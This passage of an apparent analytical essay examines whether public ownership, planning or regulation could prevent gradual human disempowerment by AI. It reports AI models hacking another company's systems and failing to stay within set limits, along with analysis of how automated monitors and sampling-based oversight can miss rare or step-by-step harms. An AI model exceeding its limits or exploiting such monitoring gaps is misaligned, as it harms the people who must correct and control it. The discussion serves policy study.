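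Drago and Laine describe how AI would replace a company's staff from the bottom up. Companies first stop hiring junior staff, because AI does their tasks and nobody has to be fired. A recession or a bad quarter then gives managers an excuse for layoffs. Middle managers go next, and eventually some boards may decide they do not need a chief executive either, which Drago and Laine label the most speculative stage. Tsyvinski found that exposed American firms posted fewer jobs, with no significant drop for senior ones. That fits the first stage, but it would also fit a milder future in which the process stopped there.

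They are less sure how far wages would fall. They quote a guess by Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance of human wages crashing below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. His reasons include that land is scarce and its owners could take a growing share of output, and that people have to eat, while AI systems could keep getting cheaper to run. These figures are one person's judgement and cover wages, not total income.

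If wages collapsed, companies could still find customers. Drago and Laine expect landowners, energy companies, states and AI firms to trade with one another, each buying what serves its own goals, while cafés lose their customers. Such an economy could grow quickly for years without selling much to ordinary people.

Ambitious outsiders would also lose their chance to rise. Rich investors today struggle to hire talented people, because they cannot always recognise talent and gifted people often turn down their money. This is why a startup can beat a wealthy rival. Once anyone with enough money can run copies of the best AI researcher, the rich can buy results directly, and those who were rich at the start stay ahead. Drago and Laine fear that people would trace their families' status back to an uncle who once worked at an AI company.

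One argument that incentives shape societies over long periods draws on research into the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could afford the best arms, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. This supports the idea that rulers share more when they need more people. But it is a broad pattern from ancient history, and weak evidence of how fast a modern democracy would change.

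The two versions disagree about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly fear that a few people will hold power over everyone else, and they expect powerful actors to remain under human control at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the rich could lose control, since owners and ministers would also hand decisions to systems they could no longer follow. Ownership therefore matters more in *The Intelligence Curse*, because making everybody an owner would directly address the danger of a small class of owners. If institutions stop responding to people of any class, the new owners would have as much difficulty influencing them as the old ones.

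Drago and Laine partly concede a weakness in their account, which is that full automation removes the return people give their rulers but does not by itself remove the vote. An elected politician who cuts most voters' incomes should lose office, whatever those voters produce. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change, and that strong democratic institutions can resist these incentives. They expect few countries to manage it, because few are as democratic and as free of corruption as Norway. So their argument is that full automation would strain democracy more than most countries could withstand.

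### Pensioners, children and people who cannot work

Rich countries already support millions of people who do no paid work. If people kept their place in society only because others needed their labour, those without paid work should fare badly, but on the whole they do not.

Pensioners are a better counterexample to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than children, because few pensioners will ever work again, while today's pupils will become workers and taxpayers. Economists who model pensions as the result of majority voting note that retired people share one clear interest and vote for it as a block. Poorer young workers also support them, because pension systems usually redistribute some money towards the low-paid. Pensioners thus have real influence through voting alone, and gaining influence this way is easier than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

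But pensioners have that influence in a society where other people work. If a government stopped paying pensions, the pensioners could not strike, but their children could, and so could the officials who process the payments and expect pensions of their own. After full automation, those children and officials would have no labor to withhold either.

People who have never been able to work are the hardest case for the relevance argument. They are too few to win elections, and governments cannot expect tax from them in return for support. Families look after them, voters know that an accident could put anyone in the same position, and many people think a decent society owes them support. Unless workers support disabled people entirely out of self-interest, that support rests partly on moral conviction.

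Foreign aid shows more clearly how much conviction achieves when the recipients have no votes or family ties in the donor country. Rich countries spend well under 1% of their national income on it, although the recipients need the money far more than most citizens of rich countries do. Drago and Laine expect that states would also find it difficult to extend a basic income to non-citizens. People feel less responsible for foreigners than for neighbours, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people who relied on goodwill alone would receive only a modest income.

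Growth would also make generosity more affordable. In the economy that grew tenfold, paying the 95 citizens their old wages would take less than 6% of output, and a mildly decent elite might pay that without much thought. Drago and Laine agree that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable after they lost power, but warn that greed and competition have no natural limit.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the original paper, gave a more pessimistic reply in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He expects people who live on a basic income to become full-time activists, because persuading the government to give their group more would be the only way left to get ahead. He also imagines that the resources that support humans could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better than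 people, until keeping "legacy" humans seems irresponsible. This is conjecture, and it depends on a society deciding that such beings count morally.

Welfare states have a good record of surviving. *The Irreversible Welfare State*, a 1980s article by Göran Therborn and Joop Roebroek, argued that the welfare state was irreversible in advanced capitalist countries as long as democracy prevailed. No rich democracy has abolished its welfare state since. But all those democracies also had large working populations, so their record cannot show whether votes would have been enough without work. Pensioners get support without having labour to withhold, but that support may still depend on a majority who do have it. States that live on oil revenue come closer to testing whether votes are enough.

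### Would faithful AI make up for lost relevance?

Critics in online discussions of the paper ask how people could lose control by accident if engineers made each AI system do what its user wants. They argue that people would ask their AI advisers what a proposed reform would lead to, and would choose a different reform if the advisers predicted that people would lose power. Honest advisers would also make it hard for a company or ministry to drift from its purpose unnoticed, and voters could intervene.

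A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* attributes a moderate version of this view to the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who regard gradual disempowerment as a problem but not an existential threat by itself. A more radical comment there holds that human disempowerment is acceptable if a better and smarter system takes over. Forecasts can't settle that moral disagreement, and most people would presumably want some say in whether to accept such a handover.

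Duvenaud replied to critics of the paper that people may have to solve a second alignment problem, aligning civilisation. He imagines a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want it to pursue world peace and others want it to put the country first, so its instructions are muddled. Factions then compete to rewrite them, and the system ends up serving the growth of one part of the power structure while everyone else permanently loses influence. The AI follows its instructions throughout. The harm comes from the people who write them, who do not include citizens outside the government.

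People could also have good advice but little bargaining power. If the managers of the public fund in the first section planned to halve the dividend, and each citizen had a perfect AI adviser, the advisers could discover the plan early, explain it and help a million people organise against it within an hour. This would be a real gain, because secrecy and poor coordination defeat many protests. But if the managers went ahead anyway, the citizens would still have nothing the managers needed that they could withhold. Another participant in the online debate imagined a polite AI that confirms its user is being disempowered, recommends a massive reform of government, and regrets that it cannot help with anything destabilising.

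Drago and Laine think AI might eventually let large groups negotiate and plan together so well that competition no longer determines what societies do. But they expect AI to replace labour before such tools and the institutions to use them are ready. If the tools and institutions came first, AI that served people faithfully could help them secure lasting rights while their work still gave them leverage.

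### Attempts to measure disempowerment

So far nobody has measured gradual disempowerment directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a conceptual scale for human agency, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and notes that any score involves moral judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single score would also hide how influence is distributed. A country where ten people decide everything could get the same score as one where everybody has a small say.

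The closest thing to direct data concerns individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for what it calls situational disempowerment in people's actual use of AI chatbots. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people to use AI, lists the three basic forms as a distorted view of reality, distorted value judgements and distorted actions. It also lists circumstances that can make them worse, such as treating the AI as an authority or becoming attached to it. For example, someone might let a chatbot convince her that her sister is plotting against her, accept its judgement that the sister is a bad person, and send the angry letter it drafted. Simply following advice does not count, and the researchers say that deferring to AI is not inherently a problem.

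*Who's in Charge?* offers a hypothesis connecting these conversations to the larger scenario. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, but the people in them have stopped acting on their own values, important work will increasingly reflect values that nobody really holds. The paper distinguishes this from gradual disempowerment, which it describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Someone could use excellent judgement with chatbots and still lose her job and political influence, so a low rate of harmful conversations would be weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

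Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, by their figures, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say the curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource states. The indicator is easy to track, but it measures how little a government needs its people's work. Norway shows that a government can need that work less and still treat its people well.

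Any measure of people's influence would also need a realistic starting point. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre today, they could not reliably force it to, because the law protects the company too. A commenter discussing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues online asked for more concrete scenarios and clearer empirical claims. One such claim is that governments become less accountable to their citizens as the share of revenue from taxing work falls, even when elections remain free. Researchers could look for that pattern before full automation, while people could still act on the findings.

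## Would common ownership end the competition that pushes people out?

The disempowerment argument relies heavily on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers. A company that kept its AI under strict human oversight would then fall behind companies that did not, perhaps until it went out of business. Managers might see what people were losing and still be unable to stop handing decisions to AI.

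The post-work left's strongest reply is that if rivalry between firms forces people out, a society that owned all the firms could end the rivalry and keep people in their jobs, where they could still withhold their labor. Common ownership would then protect people's leverage as well as their income.

### Owners who cannot choose otherwise

Marx thought that competition constrains owners as well as workers. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he described it as an outside force that makes each capitalist obey the laws of capitalist production. A factory owner who works people less than his rivals do has higher costs and may lose the factory, however kind he is. Marx cited an 1863 petition in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. The owners said that competition prevented them from cutting the hours voluntarily.

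In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (2025), the political theorist Chiara Cordelli makes a similar point about investment. Owning a factory gives its owner power over workers only while investors expect the factory to make a profit. If they stop expecting it, the owner cannot get the money to keep going, even if the machines run as well as ever. No owner controls those expectations, because investors are mostly guessing what other investors will guess. Cordelli calls the result a "rule of none", in which investment markets determine which industries grow and where the jobs go without anyone choosing the outcome.

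*Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli's slides for a 2026 talk at the Collège de France, argues that investors do not rule together as a class. They compete with one another and have no procedure for making joint decisions. Their interests also differ, since the manager of a giant fund and a pensioner with savings in it may want different things, and a worker can lose her job to the pursuit of the same returns that her pension depends on. An investor who has to cut labour costs to survive is subject to the market too.

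Her account can make owners sound more helpless than they are. A landlord does not control house prices, but he can still evict a tenant. Owners can have a great deal of power over workers and very little over the competition between owners, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues relies on that competition.

### Two producers

A simple game shows the effects and limits of changing the owners. Two producers sell the same goods, and each either keeps people in charge of its decisions or hands those decisions to AI. If both keep people in charge, each earns 10. If only one switches to AI, it wins customers from the other and earns 12, while the other earns 4. If both switch, neither wins customers from the other, but both have paid for the AI systems, so each earns 8.

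| What one producer earns | The other keeps people | The other hands over |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps people | 10 | 4 |
| It hands over | 12 | 8 |

Suppose first that both are private firms. If the rival keeps people, a firm earns 12 by handing over and 10 by keeping them. If the rival hands over, the firm earns 8 by handing over and 4 by keeping people. So both hand over and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if they both kept people. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is malicious or stupid.

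Now suppose both are worker-owned cooperatives. If the members care only about earnings, they face the same table and vote to hand over.

Members may also value having a say in their work. Suppose this is worth an extra 3 to them. If the other cooperative keeps people, keeping people is then worth 13, against 12 for handing over. If the other hands over, keeping people is worth only 7, against 8 for handing over too. Each cooperative therefore keeps people as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Members who valued their say at more than 4 would keep people regardless, though their firm might struggle to survive on earnings of 4. So cooperatives resist the handover better than private firms, but one newcomer interested only in profit could set it off. Cordelli also thinks workers' ownership is not enough, because it leaves investment to uncoordinated choices.

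A single owner of both producers earns a total of 20 if both keep people and 16 otherwise, because each producer gains customers only by taking them from the other. The owner therefore keeps people in both. This is the result the left needs, and it holds whether the owner is a state, a public fund or a private monopolist.

This result depends on each producer earning only 8 when both hand over to AI. If AI raised output so much that each earned 11, a single owner would get 22 from handing over and 20 from keeping people. An owner that counted only earnings would then hand over even without a rival. Full automation makes this case more likely, because AI is then cheaper almost everywhere. In this case, the owner would keep people in charge only if it valued that for its own sake, at more than 1 per producer.

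### A law instead of an owner

A government could also change the payoffs in the table without changing who owns the firms. If it charged each producer 5 for handing over control, a firm that did so alone would keep 7 instead of 12, and one that followed its rival would keep 3 instead of 8. Both would then do better with people in charge. The Staffordshire potters wanted a similar rule that bound their competitors as well as themselves.

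Two producers might even keep a truce without a law if they compete year after year. Each can threaten to hand over for good if the other does. The firm that breaks the truce gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that, so owners who care enough about the future will keep to it. A truce is harder to keep among a hundred firms than between two, and it fails if one good year is enough for a firm to ruin its rival. Competition law also tends to forbid such deals between private firms. A public fund with shares in both producers might arrange one, though Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill for a public AI fund would ban coordination.

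Common ownership is therefore one of several ways out of the dilemma. Its advantage over a law is that it would remove the shareholders who would profit from repeal and could pay for years of lobbying for it.

A recent case from the AI industry resembles the game between private firms. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company without a comfortable lead risks earning the 4 in the table if it is the only one that stops. The example concerns safety pauses rather than the replacement of staff, and a company can blame its rivals for something it wanted to do anyway. Still, a company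 with an unusually public commitment to caution gave up part of it for the reason the table would lead us to expect.

### Two states

Suppose the left wins everywhere, and two states each own their whole economy. Neither owner has rivals at home, but each government still has to worry about the other, and the numbers in the table can stand for national power instead of earnings. A state that hands its factories, research and military planning to AI gets 12, while a neighbour that insists on human officials and public debate gets 4. Both states therefore hand control to AI, for the same reason the two firms did.

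Common ownership within countries would therefore shift the competition from firms to countries. Ending it would require a single owner of both economies, or an agreement between the two governments that each could check. Checking would be hard, since from the outside a data centre that advises ministers looks much like one that replaces them. A government's threat to hand power to AI if the other did so first would also be a weak deterrent if a year's lead in weapons could be decisive. Cordelli says that states, like firms, are arguably subject to the pressures of capitalism, and her programme includes global controls on the movement of capital. Such controls would stop investors from punishing a country that plans its economy, but they would not reduce the threat from its neighbours.

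*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) argues that rivalry between states shapes how they treat their own people. For much of the last two centuries that rivalry arguably helped ordinary people, because governments needed them as soldiers and workers. It could hurt them if power came from machines instead. A government that spent a fifth of national output on its citizens' comfort would have less left for computing and weapons than a rival with the same output that spent a twentieth.

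The Soviet Union offers some evidence that ending market competition does not spare people from competition between states. By the early 1930s, the Soviet state owned nearly all industry and faced no competitors at home. Yet in February 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced economies and that they would crush it unless it caught up in ten. The industrial drive, and the seizure of grain that helped pay for it, contributed to a famine that killed millions. But rulers do exaggerate foreign threats to excuse what they want to do, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from rivalry and how much from Stalin.

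Inside the Soviet economy, the single owner behaved more as the left would hope, and enterprises kept many more workers than they needed. The Hungarian economist János Kornai attributed this kind of waste partly to the "soft budget constraint", meaning that the state covered firms' losses, so managers had little reason to economise. This is decent evidence that firms displace fewer people when they cannot go bankrupt. But managers also kept extra workers to meet monthly targets when supplies arrived late. A manager with an AI system that could meet the target at short notice would have had less reason to keep them.

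China today is a weaker test, because its state directs an economy full of competing firms. State-backed investors have taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of the technology companies ByteDance and Alibaba, and the government steers investment towards the industries it favours. Neither practice has obviously slowed the adoption of AI. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's State Council set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan shows that a government with a large say over its companies may use that influence to speed up AI adoption, and rivalry with the United States gives China's government one reason to do so. But Chinese technology companies still compete hard for customers at home, so the plan doesn't show what a single owner would do.

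### Planning with more than one goal

A single owner who counts only earnings hands over to AI as soon as it is productive enough, so a planned economy would need other goals and a way to act on them. Aaron Benanav set out to design such an economy in two articles for *New Left Review*. In *Más allá del capitalismo—1*, the Spanish edition of the first article, Benanav (2025) warns that a society could abolish profit and still organise everything around a single number. If it maximised output instead, it would still neglect whatever output does not measure.

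Benanav's alternative keeps markets but changes what firms can gain in them. *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Benanav, 2025) describes two digital currencies that cannot be exchanged for each other. People spend credits on their own consumption, and firms use points to buy from one another. Firms cannot save their points, invest them or turn them into anybody's income. Technical Associations, which resemble guilds and trade unions, pay the workers. Investment Boards decide which firms and projects get new points, and they include elected representatives of a sector's workers as well as consumers, local communities and technical experts. Everybody also receives basic services and a basic income.

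Under this arrangement, if one of two bakeries in the same town hands its decisions to AI and sells more bread, nobody at that bakery gets rich. Workers at the other keep their livelihoods, because the Technical Association pays their wages and they receive the basic income as well. This removes most of the reward for handing over decisions first and most of the penalty for refusing.

Some of the pressure remains, because firms that sell to consumers receive points according to their share of consumer spending. Say the two bakeries start with 50 points each, and the automated one attracts 70% of the customers. The other now has 30 points to rent its premises, buy flour and hire staff, and the price of staff varies with demand. It may have to lay people off or bring in AI as well. An Investment Board could give it extra points on condition that people stay in charge, but the board would have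 to do so deliberately and keep doing it.

Benanav accepts this much competition because he wants firms to be able to switch suppliers and try new methods. A bakery needs ovens, repairs, packaging and accounting software, and it must be free to drop a supplier who lets it down. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge that an efficient economy needs. Cordelli's answer to Hayek is much like Benanav's. She would plan investment but not consumption or people's choice of job, and she would keep markets for exchanging goods so that planners could see what people want. A central agency would set general priorities, public banks would direct credit, and local assemblies would turn the priorities into specific projects.

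Socialists disagree about how such bodies should reach decisions. In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) compares his proposal with an older one by the economist Pat Devine, which relies on negotiated coordination. Benanav gives negotiation a smaller role because he wants procedures that work even when people never agree. He seems right to plan for this, since a board that cannot settle an argument has an obvious reason to let a computer decide.

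The harder objection concerns the transition. The think tank Autonomy, introducing Benanav (2026) in *Beyond capitalism*, says that the more serious critics accept the goal and ask how a country could get there without wrecking its economy. Benanav proposes a sequence of reforms, each of which shifts the balance of power and makes the next one possible. This sounds more practical than changing everything at once, but a country halfway through the sequence would still be trading and competing with countries that had not started, and its procedures would be slower than theirs.

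### Would the planners hand over anyway?

Competition is only one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for the spread of AI. They also point out that a person takes years to train, while anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, which then works day and night. Employers must pay people at least the minimum wage, contribute to their social security and follow safety rules, but hardly any comparable rules apply to AI. Once a task looks likely to be automated, students and companies stop investing in the skills it needs, which makes automating it more necessary.

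A planner could equalise the rules and keep paying for the training, but the cheap, tireless copy would appeal to a planner as much as to a firm. If an AI system could schedule operations better than the managers of a public health service with a long waiting list and no competitor, patients would reasonably ask why they were waiting longer so that managers could keep deciding.

Both plans also give computers a large role from the start. Benanav's economy has a Data Matrix, an open ledger that records purchases as they happen and lets anyone run forecasts and test the possible effects of policy changes. One of Cordelli's replies to Hayek is that algorithms can compute efficient allocations across millions of variables. Neither wants a machine to choose society's goals, but a board that learns about its options from a forecasting system depends on how that system selects them.

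Benanav has an argument for why the final choice must stay with people, and it concerns goals that share no common measure. Suppose a town can afford one of three projects:

| Project | Homes built | Tonnes of carbon saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 200 | 3,000 |
| C | 150 | 900 |

A computer can rule out C, because A is better on both counts. It cannot rank A against B until somebody decides how many homes a tonne of carbon is worth. Benanav thinks there may be no correct answer for an algorithm to find, so the town has to argue about it and choose.

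This shows that no calculation can replace the choice, but people could still leave the choice to a machine. The town could ask an AI system to predict what its residents would choose after a month of careful discussion. If the predictions were usually good, a tired council might start to skip the discussion.

Cordelli has the better objection to that shortcut. She imagines a computer that makes your major life decisions, such as whether to have children or which career to follow. It is reliable, explains its reasons, and decides in ways you could reasonably endorse. She thinks something would still be wrong, because you could not see your life as your own doing. She uses the example against capitalism, but it applies just as well to a socialist planning agency that let AI write the plan. She recognises that planning alone does not solve the problem. Her slides compare several alternatives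 to capitalism, including a powerful green state modelled on contemporary China, which she thinks would give more control and less waste but could still leave experts in charge.

Planners who agreed with her would have a good reason to keep people deciding, and unlike a private firm, they would have no rivals to bankrupt them for acting on it. But they would still be tempted to let AI decide in return for shorter waiting lists and fewer meetings, and they would have to resist that temptation in every board, every year. Suppose an economy has 1,000 boards, and each year 2% of those that still decide for themselves begin to rubber-stamp what their AI system recommends. If none of them ever goes back, about half will have stopped deciding after 35 years, although nothing forced them to. A board could take its decisions back, but only while some of its members still knew how to make them.

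## Can the public control AI by owning it?

Those boards kept the legal right to overrule their AI systems, but it did little good once they stopped using it. Owners of ordinary companies have had a similar problem for about a century.

### Owning a company and running it

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. They classed 44% of them as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder had a large enough stake to choose the board. The shareholders owned these companies together, but each held too little to bother learning how the business worked, so the managers in effect picked their own successors. Berle and Means had to guess who controlled some of the companies, and later researchers disputed the count, but the distinction between owning a company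 and controlling it is still used.

A state fund that owned the whole of an AI company would hold all the votes and could quickly dismiss the board, but the citizens who own the fund would be in roughly the same position as the shareholders of 1932. In the fund with 100 owners, each receives a dividend of 1 unit a year. If one of them spent time worth 0.1 units on the accounts and found a way to prevent 5 units of waste, everyone's dividend would rise by 0.05 units. She would lose by doing it, although the citizens together would gain fifty times the value of her time. With 50 million owners, her dividend would rise by practically nothing.

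In democracies, opposition parties, journalists and public auditors partly remedy this problem by watching the government so that each voter doesn't have to. They could watch a public fund as well, but how much they could achieve depends on what controlling AI involves.

An owner controls an asset only if it can decide what it wants, see whether the asset is doing that, and correct or stop it if not. A landlord controls his house if he wants it kept dry, checks it after heavy rain, and can replace his builder. If he lives abroad and hears about the house only from the builder, he still owns it but has little control over it. A public that owned every share in an AI company could end up in the same position.

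### Forming a view

People would learn about a publicly owned AI company partly from AI, which has become very good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points. After 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, including the chance to practise against the AI that had beaten them, they raised it by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than AI did.

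When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A 1.9-point shift is small, but people talk to chatbots every week, and one conversation in a paid survey is poor evidence of what hundreds of conversations would do.

The timing of these conversations could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose the 100 citizens vote on whether their company may cut back human supervision of its AI systems, and 52 of them are against it. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it immediately after talking to AI. If ten of the 52 talked to the AI just before voting, about five would switch and the proposal would pass by 53 to 47. If they had talked to it months earlier, the proposal would probably have failed.

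Voters would also find it hard to filter out false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to.

Because the researchers told the AI which side to argue, the experiments show what the people who run such systems could do with them, not whether the systems would pursue aims of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all sides in a dispute had equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models would argue for. A public company that was the country's only supplier would have this power with no competitor to contradict it, and its managers would have a personal interest in any vote on their supervision.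 Public ownership could therefore make this problem worse than it is among competing private firms. Citizens could reduce the risk by splitting the company between separate public bodies, or by banning its systems from campaigning about the company itself. They would do best to adopt such rules before the managers had a reason to argue against them.

### Seeing what the systems do

Figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 give an idea of how much work an owner would have to follow. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from that month. Another system reads the records afterwards and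 flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these go to further automatic review, and only about 50 of the most urgent reach a human each week.

A billion decisions a month is more than 370 a second, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than 17,000 full-time staff. An owner could instead have an inspector check a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions contain no fault, the true fault rate is very probably below one in 1,000. But that could still mean up to a million faults a month, and a sample of that size would usually miss a rare and serious one. The inspector also has to recognise a fault, which is difficult if each step looks harmless and only the sequence does damage.

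The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and the numbers come from the company itself. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. The public would then have better information about an AI company without having to buy it, and a law could require the same of every developer. Ownership would also give the public the right to decide what the inspectors look for and to dismiss managers who obstruct them.

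### Correcting and stopping

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had already paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary reports.

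OpenAI had about as much legal control over its models as any owner could have. It trained them, employed the people who tested them, and could decide who used them. That control did not make GPT-6.1 Astra keep to its limits, but it did let OpenAI withhold the model from release. A state that had bought the company the day before would have acquired the same unreliable model and the same power not to release it.

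Stopping a system is much harder once people rely on it. Suppose the 100 citizens' whole income comes from AI systems that turn out to be leaking medical records. Switching them off for a month would cost every citizen a month's income, and hospitals that had laid off their schedulers would have nobody to take over. When ownership is wide, nearly every voter loses money if the systems stop. But a public owner has a better reason than a private company to accept the loss, because the patients are among its owners.

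Citizens' instructions would also pass through several steps before reaching the AI. Citizens elect a legislature, the legislature appoints the fund's board, the board instructs the company's managers, and the managers instruct the AI systems. If each of these four steps passed on 90% of instructions correctly, about 66% would reach the systems as the citizens meant them. The 90% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out that having several steps can help, since an honest board can block a corrupt order. But a public owner usually adds a step to those of a private company, and any body that manages AI shares for the public, including the commission in Senator Sanders's bill, would be part of such a chain.

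### The landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge thinks that owners could lose their wealth advantage as well as their control over managers. His main example is the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues cite him and narrow the example to the English landed aristocracy. Around 1800, England's great landowners held the most important form of capital and dominated both houses of Parliament. Industrialists overtook them, although industrialisation needed enormous investment and should have made the landowners stronger if owning capital were enough to keep power. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws.

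Beren explains this partly by a change in what counted as capital. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could grow much faster, and many industrialists began with a small loan and kept reinvesting. Landowners could have invested across the whole economy, but most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Investors today have a similar problem, because funds that track large listed companies leave out nearly all startups.

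He also argues that owners cannot charge the full value of something they don't understand. Suppose a farm produces 10 units a year beyond what its tenant needs to live. The landlord knows this and has other tenants waiting, so he can charge nearly 10 in rent. An industrialist who wants the same land for a factory expects to make 100. The landlord knows nothing about factories, and his neighbours also have land to let, so he asks for 15. The industrialist keeps 85 and uses it to build another factory. Beren expects AI agents that operate independently to build up money of their own in the same way, even if people owned all the capital at the start.

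These small losses add up. If newcomers took 1% of the original owners' remaining share in every round of investment, the owners would have half of their original share after 69 rounds. Beren thinks that established owners probably capture less than half of the new value in a modern economy. If they kept half of their share each time, they would have about 3% of their original share after five rounds. He expects faster growth to make the rounds shorter.

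Trammell, however, cites Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because rich investors save more and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns. While this lasts, a growing share of capital belongs to heirs rather than entrepreneurs. In the online discussion of Beren's essay, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and others replied that this covers only the families who survived. Beren accepts that many aristocrats' descendants live better than they would have without industry. The English case is therefore better evidence that owners can lose political power than that they become poor.

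How much this would affect the public depends on what it owned. Suppose an economy's companies are worth 100 units altogether, and a public fund holds 30% of them. Over the next decade those companies double in value, while new ones worth 800 appear. The fund's holding has grown from 30 to 60, but its share of all companies has fallen from 30% to 6%. A law that gave the fund 30% of every new company would have kept its share at 30%, and the fund's holding would now be worth 300. A state that owned every company outright would face no newcomers at home, but it could still lose out to foreign firms, or to AI systems that it allowed to hold money.

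Managers would still have control under all of these arrangements. The state would own the new companies, but its officials would understand them no better than the landlord understood factories.

The aristocracy also held both the state and the capital and was still displaced, so holding both does not guarantee that a group keeps either. But it was a small class that most people had reasons to resent, and the people who displaced it were workers, taxpayers and voters. A public owner would include the whole population, which is harder to outvote. Beren expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and welfare states to go on sharing out a large surplus. This gives some support for public ownership over ownership by scattered private shareholders.

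His own remedy, however, is regulation. He would ban the creation of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he would require AI systems to have a human in the loop, or at least to be open to human audit and control. He thinks companies have little reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term aims instead of its users'. A reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can work steadily towards a distant goal is worth more than one who needs new instructions every day. If that reader is right, enforcing such rules will mean resisting strong commercial pressure, and a public owner that wanted higher dividends would face the same pressure.

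### When the state pays its owners

Kulveit and colleagues object more generally that using one institution to correct another, such as the state to correct the economy, puts more strain on the first. If automation ends wages and the government replaces them with payments, people depend less on markets and more on the government. Keeping the economy responsive to people then depends on keeping the state responsive to them, when it has less need of their taxes.

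Suppose the residents of one district protest against a new data centre, and the minister responsible for dividends announces a three-month review of that district's payments. Before full automation, the residents would have kept their wages, and the treasury would have worried about losing tax if they stopped working. After full automation, the review could take away all their income while costing the treasury nothing. Even if the minister cancelled no payments, the review could frighten other districts out of protesting.

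Kulveit and colleagues think other remedies would have the same problem. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would have to decide what counted as acceptable expression, which would give it more influence over what voters believe. If citizens got more direct power over the state, whoever shaped their beliefs would have more influence over the state. They doubt that direct democracy would satisfy people's wishes better in the long run.

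This is a strong argument against relying on redistribution alone, but a much weaker one against redistributing at all. Without any payments, the 95 citizens who own no capital would depend on the goodwill of five owners they could not vote out. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list progressive taxes on AI revenue among the measures worth trying, both to give people money and to subsidise human work in important sectors.

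A public owner could also make the minister's threat harder to carry out. Each citizen could hold a personal account with a fixed claim on the fund's earnings, courts could enforce the payments, and several independent funds could share the assets so that no single minister controlled them all. These safeguards would make abuse slower and more visible, but they would still need judges, officials and police who will act against a government. The evidence from oil states will help show how often such people do.

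### Slower and more legible systems

A public owner might avoid much of this by choosing AI that people can follow. It could limit how fast its systems act, require them to give reasons in plain language, and keep people in charge of large decisions. Private companies lose profit when they do this, and their shareholders complain, but a public owner could decide that the loss was worth it. Raj reports that Anthropic gave about 6% of the computing power in its AI research to safety work in a sample week of July 2026. A public that owned such a company could order it to raise that share to 20%.

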